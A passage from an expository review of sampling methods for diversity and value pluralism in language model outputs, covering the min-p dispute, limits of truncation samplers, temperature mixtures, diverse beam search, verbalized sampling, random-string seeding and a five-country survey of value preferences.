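A cut-off that kept text coherent at high temperatures would make more of this variety usable. Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. At T = 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of the same maths problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it scored 24.6% with min-p at T = 3 and 0.5% with top-p. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Min-p evidently kept the model able to name an option, but the score is no evidence that it preserved any knowledge. At T = 0.7 the two samplers were about equal.

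In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claims about min-p. Their most serious objection concerns the human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had compared min-p only with top-p, omitting the ratings of sampling without a cut-off, which were a third of the data. They had also pooled all conditions in one test, including one with top-p at the very restrictive setting of 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues tested quality and diversity separately in the condition meant to give high diversity, comparing min-p with both alternatives at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over sampling without a cut-off at T = 3 remained significant. They also found from the participants' comments that more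 people preferred having no cut-off than preferred min-p.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study with a longer text, a new rubric and a less restrictive top-p. They also changed the program to apply temperature before the cut-off instead of after. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the new data as showing that min-p beat the other samplers only in conditions where every sampler scored worse than it could have at a lower temperature.

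The maths results depended on how much tuning each sampler received. Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models in base and post-trained versions at 31 temperatures, with six settings for each cut-off, using about 6,000 GPU-hours. When every sampler had the same number of attempts to find its best settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models. In the original comparison by a language-model judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim about how many software projects had adopted min-p.

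The two papers partly answer different questions. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature because users usually choose one and keep it. For someone committed to T = 2, min-p seems safer than top-p on tests with checkable answers, but someone free to choose the temperature has little reason to expect a gain from min-p. The raters judged the diversity of stories, and neither side counted stances, so these results don't show whether min-p would produce more minority views than a lower temperature without it.

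### Acceptable tokens far down the list

Every cut-off relies on suitable tokens ranking highest. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and argue that the main obstacle to diversity is the model's distribution, regardless of the sampler. They call an answer valid if it is an acceptable response to the prompt, and a token valid if it can lead to at least one valid answer. A model is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one, and shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it can lead to.

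The second definition assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable. If there were one valid text for going and one for staying, a shape-calibrated model would produce each half the time, regardless of how many people favoured each. The ideal in this work is therefore even coverage of the acceptable answers, which suits Overton pluralism better than distributional pluralism.

To find out where valid tokens rank, the researchers forced a model to continue a text with a particular token, then let it finish the answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. A second model judged the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to write a short story that began with "In". Its first choice was the year 2045. The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the token ranked 35,007th led to a faultless story about Darth Vader's castle.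 A cut-off low enough to admit that token would also admit thousands that spoil the text.

The researchers extended the procedure to three consecutive tokens, with ten combinations of prompts and starting points. At each step they measured precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain possible. Even the best possible cut-off, which could change at every step, had to trade one for the other, and the trade-off worsened from the first token to the third. The paper covers 14 models, and larger ones in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did only slightly better. The validity judgments are approximate, since the judge agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 completions. The judge was also instructed to treat any non-English text as an error, so which answers count as lost depends on how validity is defined.

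Small losses at each token become large ones over a whole answer. The paper's first theorem concerns steps at which any cut-off strict enough to exclude nearly all invalid tokens also loses a fixed fraction of the valid continuations. If there are $m$ such steps and a developer wants at least a share $1-\delta$ of the answers to be valid, then

$$\text{recall} \le (1-\delta)^{-C} e^{-cm}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $C$. Suppose there are 20 of these steps, and that any cut-off whose kept tokens are at least 95% valid loses at least 20% of the valid continuations. If 80% of complete answers must be valid, precision can fall below 95% at only about four steps, because 0.95 multiplied by itself four times is already 0.81. At the remaining sixteen or so, the losses multiply, and at most about 3% of the valid answers stay within reach. The theorem describes a decoder that draws uniformly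 from the tokens it keeps. Ordinary samplers favour the more probable ones and so make fewer errors for the same cut-off, but the multiplication of losses applies to them as well.

The second theorem assumes that every valid token ranks above every invalid one, and shows that temperature alone would still trade diversity against validity. Each token in the ranking is assumed to be $r$ times as probable as the one before it, and a higher temperature moves $r$ towards 1. If the first $v$ tokens are valid, the invalid ones together have a probability of about $r^v$. With two valid tokens, a 60/40 split between them requires $r = 2/3$, which leaves 44% for invalid tokens. Limiting invalid tokens to 10% requires an $r$ of at most 0.32, which makes the split between the valid tokens 76/24 at its most even.

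These losses also compound as the output gets longer. The paper measures diversity as the effective number of different valid answers (the exponential of the entropy) divided by the number of all valid answers. When at least $1-\epsilon$ of the answers are valid, diversity is at most $e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$, where $m$ counts the steps with a real choice. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, $c(\epsilon)$ approaches ln 2, so each such step roughly halves this bound. With 20 steps like the 76/24 one, diversity is at most 6%. Real distributions do not fall by a constant ratio. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a steep drop over the first few tokens followed by a long, slowly declining tail, and they present the theorem to explain the mechanism, not to describe any model.

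To measure how much diversity is lost in practice because of the ranking, the researchers built an oracle filter that uses validity labels, which ordinary decoders don't have. The oracle sampled the first two tokens only from those labeled valid, and the rest of the answer continued as usual. For the ordinary cut-offs, the researchers searched many settings for the greatest diversity with at least 80% valid answers. The table shows diversity of meaning (higher is more diverse) and overlap in wording (lower is more diverse).

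| Method | Diversity of meaning | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Two tokens were enough to make a visible difference, although results varied widely around these averages (by 0.11 to 0.21). The oracle also seems to have drawn uniformly from 1,000 valid tokens, so part of its advantage may come from ignoring the model's probabilities rather than from knowing better which tokens are valid.

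Two further tests had exact lists of valid answers, so they needed no judge. One asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. A cut-off given only the number of valid tokens, which kept that many from the top of the ranking, achieved perfect validity and diversity. This worked because the valid tokens ranked first, and a very high temperature does not reduce validity once the invalid tokens are gone. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. The other test asked for random digits. With Olmo 3 7B, the trade-off between validity and diversity was worse for sequences of four digits than for sequences of two. Across four model families, using the number of valid tokens as the cut-off often nearly solved the problem when the digits were unconstrained. It did not when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, because valid and invalid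 tokens were then mixed in the ranking.

These tests do not settle whether the case for staying resembles a US state or Darth Vader's castle. "Stay" is an obvious second choice for the first word and probably ranks high. An argument from an unfamiliar religious tradition may need several unlikely tokens in a row, and the compounding that both theorems describe would then apply.

### Tuning and mixing temperatures

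If no temperature suits every question, a developer could draw some answers at a low temperature and others at a high one. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, calculated how much the best possible mixture would improve pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@K is the same as coverage, but with a correct solution in place of a stance. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

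The best mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of $K$. Most of this gain disappeared in comparison with a single temperature chosen to suit $K$. In the simplest case, with two questions that have different best temperatures, a mixture beats the compromise temperature only if the compromise is less than half as likely to succeed on each question as that question's own best temperature. Otherwise, too many of the mixture's attempts at each question use settings that suit the other. Spreading attempts evenly over the whole temperature range did somewhat worse than careful tuning, but it is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tune.

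The choice of temperature also matters most when a success takes about as many attempts as the developer can make. Orly and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success, which is 12 for a stance with a probability of 8%. Temperature can therefore make a large difference to a set of ten answers, as in the rise from 57% to 92%. It makes almost no difference to a set of a hundred, which would miss the stance only about once in 4,000 times even at T = 1. These estimates apply to value questions only by analogy, since every task in the study had answers that a program could check.

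### Whether another draw changes the values

Repeatedly sampling the same model gives direct evidence on values. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied models with seven to nine billion parameters from five families, before and after post-training. They gave the models 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 63 survey questions on contested public issues, and asked for a fixed number of arguments, starting with those closest to the model's own preferences. GPT-4o then assigned each argument values, such as honesty or privacy, from a list of 301. Values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher. Nair and Wang drew ten long answers at T = 0.9 and correlated the resulting value rankings.

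Post-training made the rankings more consistent from one draw to the next, which fits the narrowing of content that other researchers had found. Rankings were more stable for the everyday dilemmas than for the public issues, and one model, OLMo 7B, was inconsistent throughout. So for most post-trained models, drawing again at an ordinary temperature tends to return similar priorities. But because the method averages each value's position over many questions, a model with a stable ranking could still have recommended opposite actions on different draws of the same dilemma. The priorities also varied with the form of the answer, as rankings derived from the models' one-word decisions correlated only weakly with those from their long answers.

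Stability across temperatures looks even greater in *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, though the result is easy to overinterpret. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and to reply only with "A" or "B". From many such choices, they estimated how strongly a model favours each outcome. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the estimates at different temperatures correlated at more than 0.99.

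Rank preservation predicts nearly this result. When the answer is a single token, temperature can bring a 92/8 choice closer to 77/23, but the same option stays ahead. All the estimated preferences then shrink towards indifference by roughly the same factor, and a common factor does not change a correlation coefficient. The finding confirms that temperature preserves the order of a model's preferences, but it does not show that the proportion of answers for each option stayed the same, which distributional pluralism requires. The number of draws per question affected the estimates more than temperature did, perhaps because ten draws from a 92/8 split contain no minority answer in 43% of cases.

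In close decisions, GPT-4o often chose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B", regardless of which outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference and average over both orders of the options, which turns a consistent preference for one letter into a 50/50 split between the outcomes. A researcher who raised the temperature but always listed the options in the same order would misread a preference for a letter as a preference for a stance.

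## Answers drawn as a set: diverse search, lists and verbalized probabilities

Separate calls to a chat model repeat one another because each answer is generated without the others as input. If answers split 92/8 on the job abroad, two independent answers take the same stance about 85% of the time. Negatively correlated sampling reduces this repetition by producing answers as a set, so that including one answer makes similar ones less likely.

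Dependence between answers can raise coverage only so far by itself. If each of ten answers has an 8% chance of favouring staying, a set contains 0.8 such answers on average. Even if no set contained two of them, only 80% of sets would contain one, compared with 57% for independent draws. To cover both stances in more than 80% of sets, a method has to make answers favouring staying more common overall, which changes the model's proportions.

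### Diverse beam search

Before today's chat models, researchers were already working on making outputs less alike. Programs that translated sentences or captioned images commonly used beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random. At each step, it extends a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, with every possible token and keeps the most probable results. As Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Diverse Beam Search*, most finished texts tend to descend from a single high-scoring beam, so they differ only slightly.

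Searching for the best set of beams at every step would solve this directly, but the number of possible sets can easily reach 10⁶⁰. Diverse beam search instead divides the beams into groups and extends one group at a time. The first group runs ordinary beam search. For later groups, the program lowers the score of any token that earlier groups chose at the same position. In the simplest version, a token $y$ contributes

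$$\log p(y) - \lambda\, n(y)$$

to the score, where $n(y)$ is the number of times earlier groups chose it there and λ is the strength of the penalty. The groups can run in parallel, each one step behind the last, so $G$ groups need about $T+G$ steps for a text of $T$ tokens instead of $T \times G$.

Each earlier use of a token multiplies its probability by $e^{-\lambda}$. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most tasks, while excessively high values produced ungrammatical text. In the temperature example, the model began with "Go" with probability 0.64, "She" with 0.16 and "Stay" with 0.09. If each group has one beam and λ = 0.8, the first two groups begin with "Go", the third with "She", the fourth with "Go" and the fifth with "Stay". At λ = 0.5, "Stay" first appears in the seventh group. Groups that share a first word separate later, where the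 model has two nearly equal options. After post-training, those options are more likely to differ in wording or reasons than in stance.

The number of groups that reach "Stay" depends on λ and the total number of groups, not on anybody's opinions. This penalty also counts "Accept" as different from "Go", although both express stance A. Vijayakumar and colleagues allow for other measures of difference, including distances between numerical representations of sentences. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) generalises the idea by scoring the whole set of candidates jointly at each step, but its translation case study again measures similarity by overlapping word sequences.

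### Lists and repeated requests

Diverse beam search needs the model's token probabilities, which users of closed models often cannot obtain. A prompt can make answers depend on one another without these probabilities. If a user asks for five different answers at once, the model writes them as one text, so each answer depends on those before it. If the first answer recommends going, the second is less likely to recommend it too, because the prompt asked for different answers. A user can get a similar effect by asking for "another answer" in the same conversation, because the model's input then includes its earlier replies.

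In verbalized sampling, the model also writes a list, but gives a probability for each answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend instructing the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and to give each a numeric probability. The table compares the methods for a total of 30 answers.

| Method | Request | What one call draws | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | One answer | One answer, without access to the others | 30 |
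| List | Five different answers | Five answers, each dependent on those before it | 6 |
| Repeated request | Another answer, in the same conversation | One answer, dependent on all earlier ones | 30 |
| Verbalized sampling | Five answers with probabilities | Five answers and five numbers | 6 |

A list takes fewer calls, but it wastes computation when someone wants a single answer, because the model still has to write all five. Repeated requests in one conversation cannot run in parallel, and the model has more to read with every turn. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that very long lists reduce quality, so they split the 30 answers into lists of five. Answers can repeat across these lists because the model writes each list independently. One of their variants avoids this by asking for five more answers in the same conversation.

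The simplest list for the running example has two items, one for going and one for staying. It covers both stances, but splits them 50/50 whether the population divides 60/40 or 95/5. For two-item lists to average 60/40, one in five would have to recommend going twice and omit staying, so they can't match that split and also cover both stances every time. The 50/50 list is adequate for Overton pluralism, provided readers don't take equal space to mean equal support.

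### The most likely reply to each request

Stated probabilities can resolve this conflict, because the list can include both stances and the probabilities can give each one's share. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that verbalized sampling can restore the base model's distribution even if post-training has narrowed a model as far as possible. They assume that the model gives only the most probable reply to each prompt, and they consider three requests.

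A model with no variety left gives the same reply every time it receives the same request. If asked for one answer, it always returns the base model's most probable answer, such as "go". If asked for a list, it always returns the same list, but a program that picks an item at random gives each of $k$ different answers a probability of $1/k$. If asked for a distribution, it always returns the same list with the same numbers, such as "go" at 60% and "stay" at 40%, and a program that picks items according to those numbers reproduces the 60/40 split. In their abstract for the ICML machine learning conference, Zhang, Yu and colleagues say more informally that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to produce a single typical answer.

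For the third request, the proof sets the stated probabilities equal to the base model's. It therefore shows only that a list with probabilities can represent the base model's distribution, not that a model will state the right probabilities. A model whose distribution has shifted to 92/8 might just as well write 92% and 8%. The paper acknowledges that any error in the stated probabilities carries over to the result.

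Verbalized probabilities also differ less from plain lists for stances than for texts, because a plain list can split stances unevenly. If a list of five different texts has three arguments for going and two for staying, a random pick will argue for going 60% of the time. Verbalized probabilities are still more precise, since a list of five can only express multiples of 20%.

### Stories, poems and stages of training

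Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared the methods on creative writing, using 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. They measured diversity by how far apart the answers were in meaning. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of independent draws. The gain was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller counterparts, and the quality of the smaller models' answers fell more.

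Human ratings help separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the list. Thirty annotators per task rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Independent draws | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but much less of it for poems and stories, where also asking for probabilities seems to have had its own effect. These tests used every answer on the list instead of sampling by the stated probabilities, so asking for probabilities apparently changes which answers the model writes.

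The researchers measured how much of the base model's diversity the method recovers using Tülu 3, a family of models with published copies from each stage of post-training. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. When poems were requested separately, the score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 10.8% after training on preferences. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training. After preference training, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for separate requests.

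A different prompt could therefore still elicit much of the variety in Tülu. But 66.8% is a ratio of two diversity scores, and the poems that produced the recovered score may not resemble the ones the base model would have written. The test also did not cover stances, for which there might be only two or three broad options to recover.

Verbalized sampling also lets a user ask for answers below a probability threshold, such as 10%, and lower thresholds produced more diversity. This works for jokes because the supply of unlikely ones is almost unlimited. If a model treated the two stances on the job abroad as its possible answers, the same instruction would exclude both the 60% view and the 40% view, leaving only positions that hardly anyone takes.

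### Frequencies in text and among people

In the most direct test of the stated probabilities, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet generate names of US states with probabilities. They averaged the probabilities over ten trials and compared them with how often each name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.12, whereas requests for a single state kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas.

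A divergence of 0.12 is fairly close across fifty states, but it would be a poor result for a question with two answers. If the calculation uses natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.12 from a 60/40 split means a split of about 82/18. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training data.

In a broader test, the researchers asked 40 questions with many correct answers and drew 100 answers to each, in lists of 20. Verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers than independent draws or plain lists, and its answer frequencies were closer to those in RedPajama. Almost all the answers were correct under every method. The researchers counted how often each answer appeared on the lists and ignored the stated probabilities, so the test supports using the prompt but doesn't show whether those probabilities are accurate.

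Matching RedPajama means matching how often people write something, not how many people believe it. Suppose 60% of a population would advise the woman to go, but 80% of the texts on the subject do, because careers websites publish a great deal about jobs abroad. A model that recovered the text frequencies perfectly would then give an 80/20 split. Some people also write far more than others, and most people who care for a parent never publish anything about it. This problem doesn't arise for state names, because they aren't opinions. For value questions, success on the states test would at best show that a model can recover the base model's distribution, including any distortions in it. Asking a model to estimate the results of a survey is a different task, with separate evidence.

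The donation dialogues can be used to compare models with people instead of text. In the original experiment, one participant tried to persuade another to give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children. Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave models the personal details of the people being persuaded and had the models play them in 200 test conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the persuader. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies, and the program chose one, either according to the stated probabilities or uniformly at random.

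Verbalized sampling produced a distribution of donations closer to the human one than single replies did. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on 739 of the human dialogues, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the median human donation than that smaller model did. The simulated people also hesitated more. One said every cent went on rent, then offered ten cents, and finally kept the full two dollars because money for groceries was tight that week.

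Of the paper's tests, this one comes closest to measuring how values are distributed, since it compares a spread of choices with those of real participants. The measure is still indirect, because someone who keeps the two dollars for groceries may care about children as much as a donor does. The method also used descriptions of the individual participants, which a developer who wants to know how a population divides will not usually have.

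### A plain request for all answers

Verbalized sampling has not always outperformed plain lists. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every answer they could, with and without probabilities. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. For simple questions with a fixed set of correct answers, such as the days of the week, the score measures how many of those answers the model listed.

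They tried each request both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions the model reads first. The original recommendation for verbalized sampling was to use the system prompt. The table gives the scores in per cent after 50 answers.

| Request | Simple questions, Llama 8B | Simple questions, GPT-4o | Open-ended questions, Llama 8B | Open-ended questions, GPT-4o |
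|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, plain | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| User's message, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| System prompt, plain | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities in the user's message slightly improved the score in one column and reduced it in the other three. Asking for them in the system prompt helped Llama on simple questions and otherwise made almost no difference. The placement and wording of the request mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling performs about as well as their plain request or worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

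This side comparison used two older models and changed the method by asking for all answers instead of five. Its score measures quality as well as variety, but not proportion, which is the only thing that stated probabilities could in principle add. Still, the result gives a developer who only wants coverage a good reason to try the plain request first.

In both papers, lists produced more variety than independent draws. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per question under three prompts, which asked for one answer, two answers or all possible answers at a time. With a model picked at random for each question, the number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 to 18.3, then 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5, then 3.7, on a scale of 1 to 10. Even GPT-5.4, which wrote about seven answers per list, produced only 27 distinct answers among 50. Much of the repetition probably occurred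 because the lists were generated independently of one another.

Later answers in a list were also worse on average and more uneven in quality. On another set of questions, asking for all answers made each about two-thirds shorter than asking for one. If a chat model usually puts the majority view first, the minority view may receive a shorter and weaker defence. Nobody has tested this for stances, but a developer could reduce the risk by first asking for a list of positions and then for a full answer on each in a separate call.

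### Choosing by a random string

A model can also vary its answers without seeing earlier ones if it has a source of randomness within a single reply. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from the characters. The user either gives the desired probabilities or leaves the model to infer them.

To divide answers 60/40, the model can add up the numerical codes of the characters and divide the sum by five. A remainder of 0, 1 or 2 means "go", and 3 or 4 means "stay". The codes for "k7Qz" add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 0, so the answer is "go". If the last letter is "x" instead, the sum is 363, the remainder is 3 and the answer is "stay". Misaki and Akiba found that models often devise this procedure themselves. For unequal probabilities, they tend to choose a more elaborate one that also depends on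 the order of the characters.

The string does not need to be perfectly random, because adding many characters averages out their biases. Suppose a model chooses among $M$ remainders, where $M$ is a prime number, and draws the characters independently. Let $d_i$ be the total variation distance between character $i$'s remainders and an even distribution, meaning the largest error in the probability of any group of remainders. The error in the final remainder is then at most

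$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

before the ordinary sampling error from a limited number of answers. With five remainders and a distance of 0.25 for every character, ten characters reduce the bound to about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If each distance is 0.5 or more, a longer string does not reduce the bound. Characters in a model's string are not really independent, but a second theorem covers dependent ones for a suitable random choice of calculation, as long as no character is too predictable from those before it.

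Misaki and Akiba tested five models on tasks such as answering "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70%. They made 100 independent calls per task and repeated this ten times. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) multiplied by 1,000. A pseudo-random number generator scored 1.9.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
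| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |

When the ordinary prompt told GPT-4o to follow a 30/70 split, it gave only the majority answer, and its score is exactly what a model would get by answering "tails" every time. With the random string, its typical error in a run of 100 was about 12 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1's was no larger than sampling error alone would produce. In further tests with DeepSeek-R1, the method also did better than drawing 100 choices in sequence with the earlier ones visible. Models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may fail at the arithmetic, and a model that uses only the first character of its string can reintroduce a bias.

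When the proportions are known, a developer hardly needs these methods, because an ordinary program can pick "go" 60% of the time and tell the model which option to argue for. Misaki and Akiba accept that an external generator is a plausible alternative in such cases. They see more need for their method in open-ended tasks, where the model also has to think of the options. They tested it on NoveltyBench, which measures variety, by drawing eight answers per question from DeepSeek-R1. In the opinion category, the random string raised the number of distinct answers from 4.35 to 5.87. Raising the temperature to 1 gave fewer distinct answers, 5.04, but a higher usefulness score, 4.92 compared with 4.35.

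The models' written reasoning shows that, for most kinds of question, they tended to list possible answers and use the string to pick one, which produced most of that variety. If a model's list for the job abroad were "go", "stay" and "find a compromise", picking evenly would give each option a third of the answers, whatever share of people favoured it.

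## Negatively correlated sampling tested against people in five countries

Tests of list prompts have mostly counted distinct jokes, poems or names of states, which gives little evidence about values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked people in five countries which values they preferred in a chatbot's replies and measured how often models' replies reflected those values. Replies sampled separately often left out traditional and survival values. Asking for four replies with diverse values in a single request produced those values much more often, and also made it easier to train a model towards any of the values tested.

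### What people chose

The researchers ran a pilot study to decide which values to test. About 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged replies to ten prompts and wrote their own replies to four more. The two Inglehart–Welzel scales (traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression) separated people's preferences better than gender roles or individualism versus collectivism did.

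For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each country. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or what to say in a wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Of these prompts, 70% concerned the two scales. Each participant saw 20 randomly selected prompts and chose one of four short replies to each. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all the replies. One of the four was its default reply. The researchers picked the other three by hand from replies the model had written to express different values, one for each end of the scale and one for the middle.

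Participants scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression reply, 0.5 for a balanced reply, and 0 for a traditional or survival reply, and their position on each scale was their average score. In every country the averages clustered around the middle, but many people fell in each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales. The distributions were similar across the five countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel derived the scales from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If they are right, giving each country its own model would not resolve most of the disagreement among users about how a chatbot should reply in such conversations.

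It is less clear how much of the spread reflects stable differences between people. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. The main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which made up 61% of choices in the United States, leaving about three per scale. After three random choices among the curated replies, a person would score below the middle of a given scale 37% of the time. People without firm preferences would therefore also cluster around the middle, spread over all four quadrants and look alike in every country. The survey is good evidence that people often choose traditional and survival replies when they can, but weaker evidence that the same people choose them consistently.

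The popularity of the default reply also complicates the result. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, while random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two replies at that end of the scale and only one at the other. When they included it, the scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values, and many people in every country still scored on the survival side. Excluding the default reply is reasonable for comparing the ends of a scale, but it hides that Americans chose this reply more often than the three curated ones combined. They may have liked its values or found it better written, since a reply produced to express a value can sound forced.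 Either way, a model that always gave its default reply would miss about four in ten American choices.

### How the models scored

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote 20 open-ended replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced one that participants had seen, and judged which was more secular-rational or more oriented towards self-expression. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and if the two judgments differed, the researchers used the one with the higher probability.

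On the curated replies, whose values the researchers had already labeled, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time on the first scale and 88% to 91% on the second, depending on the language. Ordinary replies are probably harder to judge, because nobody selected them to be distinct. The judge also had almost no way to declare a tie, so a reply could count as secular just because it leaves out religion and the balanced reply mentions it.

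In English, nearly all the models' average scores lay in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. To get the study's best-known figure, that the models align with only 41% of human preferences, the researchers took the lowest model average on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. For instance, if the lowest averages were 0.55 and 0.6, a person who scored 0.7 and 0.65 would count, but a person who scored 0.7 and 0.5 would not.

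The 41% counts people who fall inside boundaries set by the lowest-scoring model on each scale. There is no upper limit, so it includes people more secular than any model. It is not the share of conversations in which a model gave people the reply they wanted. Chance can also produce a similar number, since people who made three random choices per scale would fall inside the boundaries about 40% of the time if both were at 0.5. The figure alone therefore can't show how many people hold values that the models neglect. Counting which values appear in sets of replies avoids this problem.

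### Four draws or one request

Developers who collect preferences usually show people at most four replies at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked how often four separate draws included at least one reply expressing a given value. Averaged over the models, this happened 15% of the time for traditional values and 30% of the time for survival values.

Changing the temperature did not solve this. The researchers also sampled at two lower temperatures. One was 0, and the other is given as 0.5 in the main text but 0.1 in the appendix. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that infers cultural values from models' choices in short scenarios, also found that temperature had a negligible effect on a model's value profile within the ranges vendors recommend.

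If every prompt were alike, the coverage of four draws would determine the chance $p$ that a single reply is traditional:

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.04$$

A 95% chance of at least one traditional reply would then take $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ draws, or about 74. This is a minimum for average coverage of 95%, because real prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a traditional reply, and that variation raises the number of draws needed. In the extreme case, 15% of prompts would always produce a traditional reply and the rest never would, so coverage would stay at 15% however many replies the program drew.

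As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues tested negatively correlated sampling, which they implemented with a prompt. In one call, they asked a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each began. The prompt did not name the Inglehart–Welzel scales. The table gives the measured coverage and what it implies if prompts are alike.

| | Traditional | Survival |
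|---|---|---|
| Coverage of four separate draws | 15% | 30% |
| Implied chance per draw | 4% | 8.5% |
| Separate draws needed for 95% coverage | 74 | 34 |
| Coverage of one request for four replies | 60% | 53% |
| Separate draws needed to match that request | 23 | 9 |

Negative correlation explains only part of the gain. As with the ten answers about the job abroad, dependence between replies can raise coverage only so far by itself. For traditional values, separate draws give 15%, and negative correlation alone could raise that to 16% if all prompts were equally likely to get a traditional reply. If prompts differ, the limit is higher, because negative correlation helps most where traditional replies are neither very rare nor very common, but it is still no more than 22%. The corresponding limit for survival values is 44%. Measured coverage was 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival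 values, so the request must also have made these replies more common overall. Much of the gain for traditional values comes from asking for values, and a request for four "different" replies that didn't mention values might achieve far less.

A sampler with a more formal basis makes the choice of what should differ explicit. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. For two equally good answers with similarity $s$, the weight of the pair is the determinant

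$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-s^2$$

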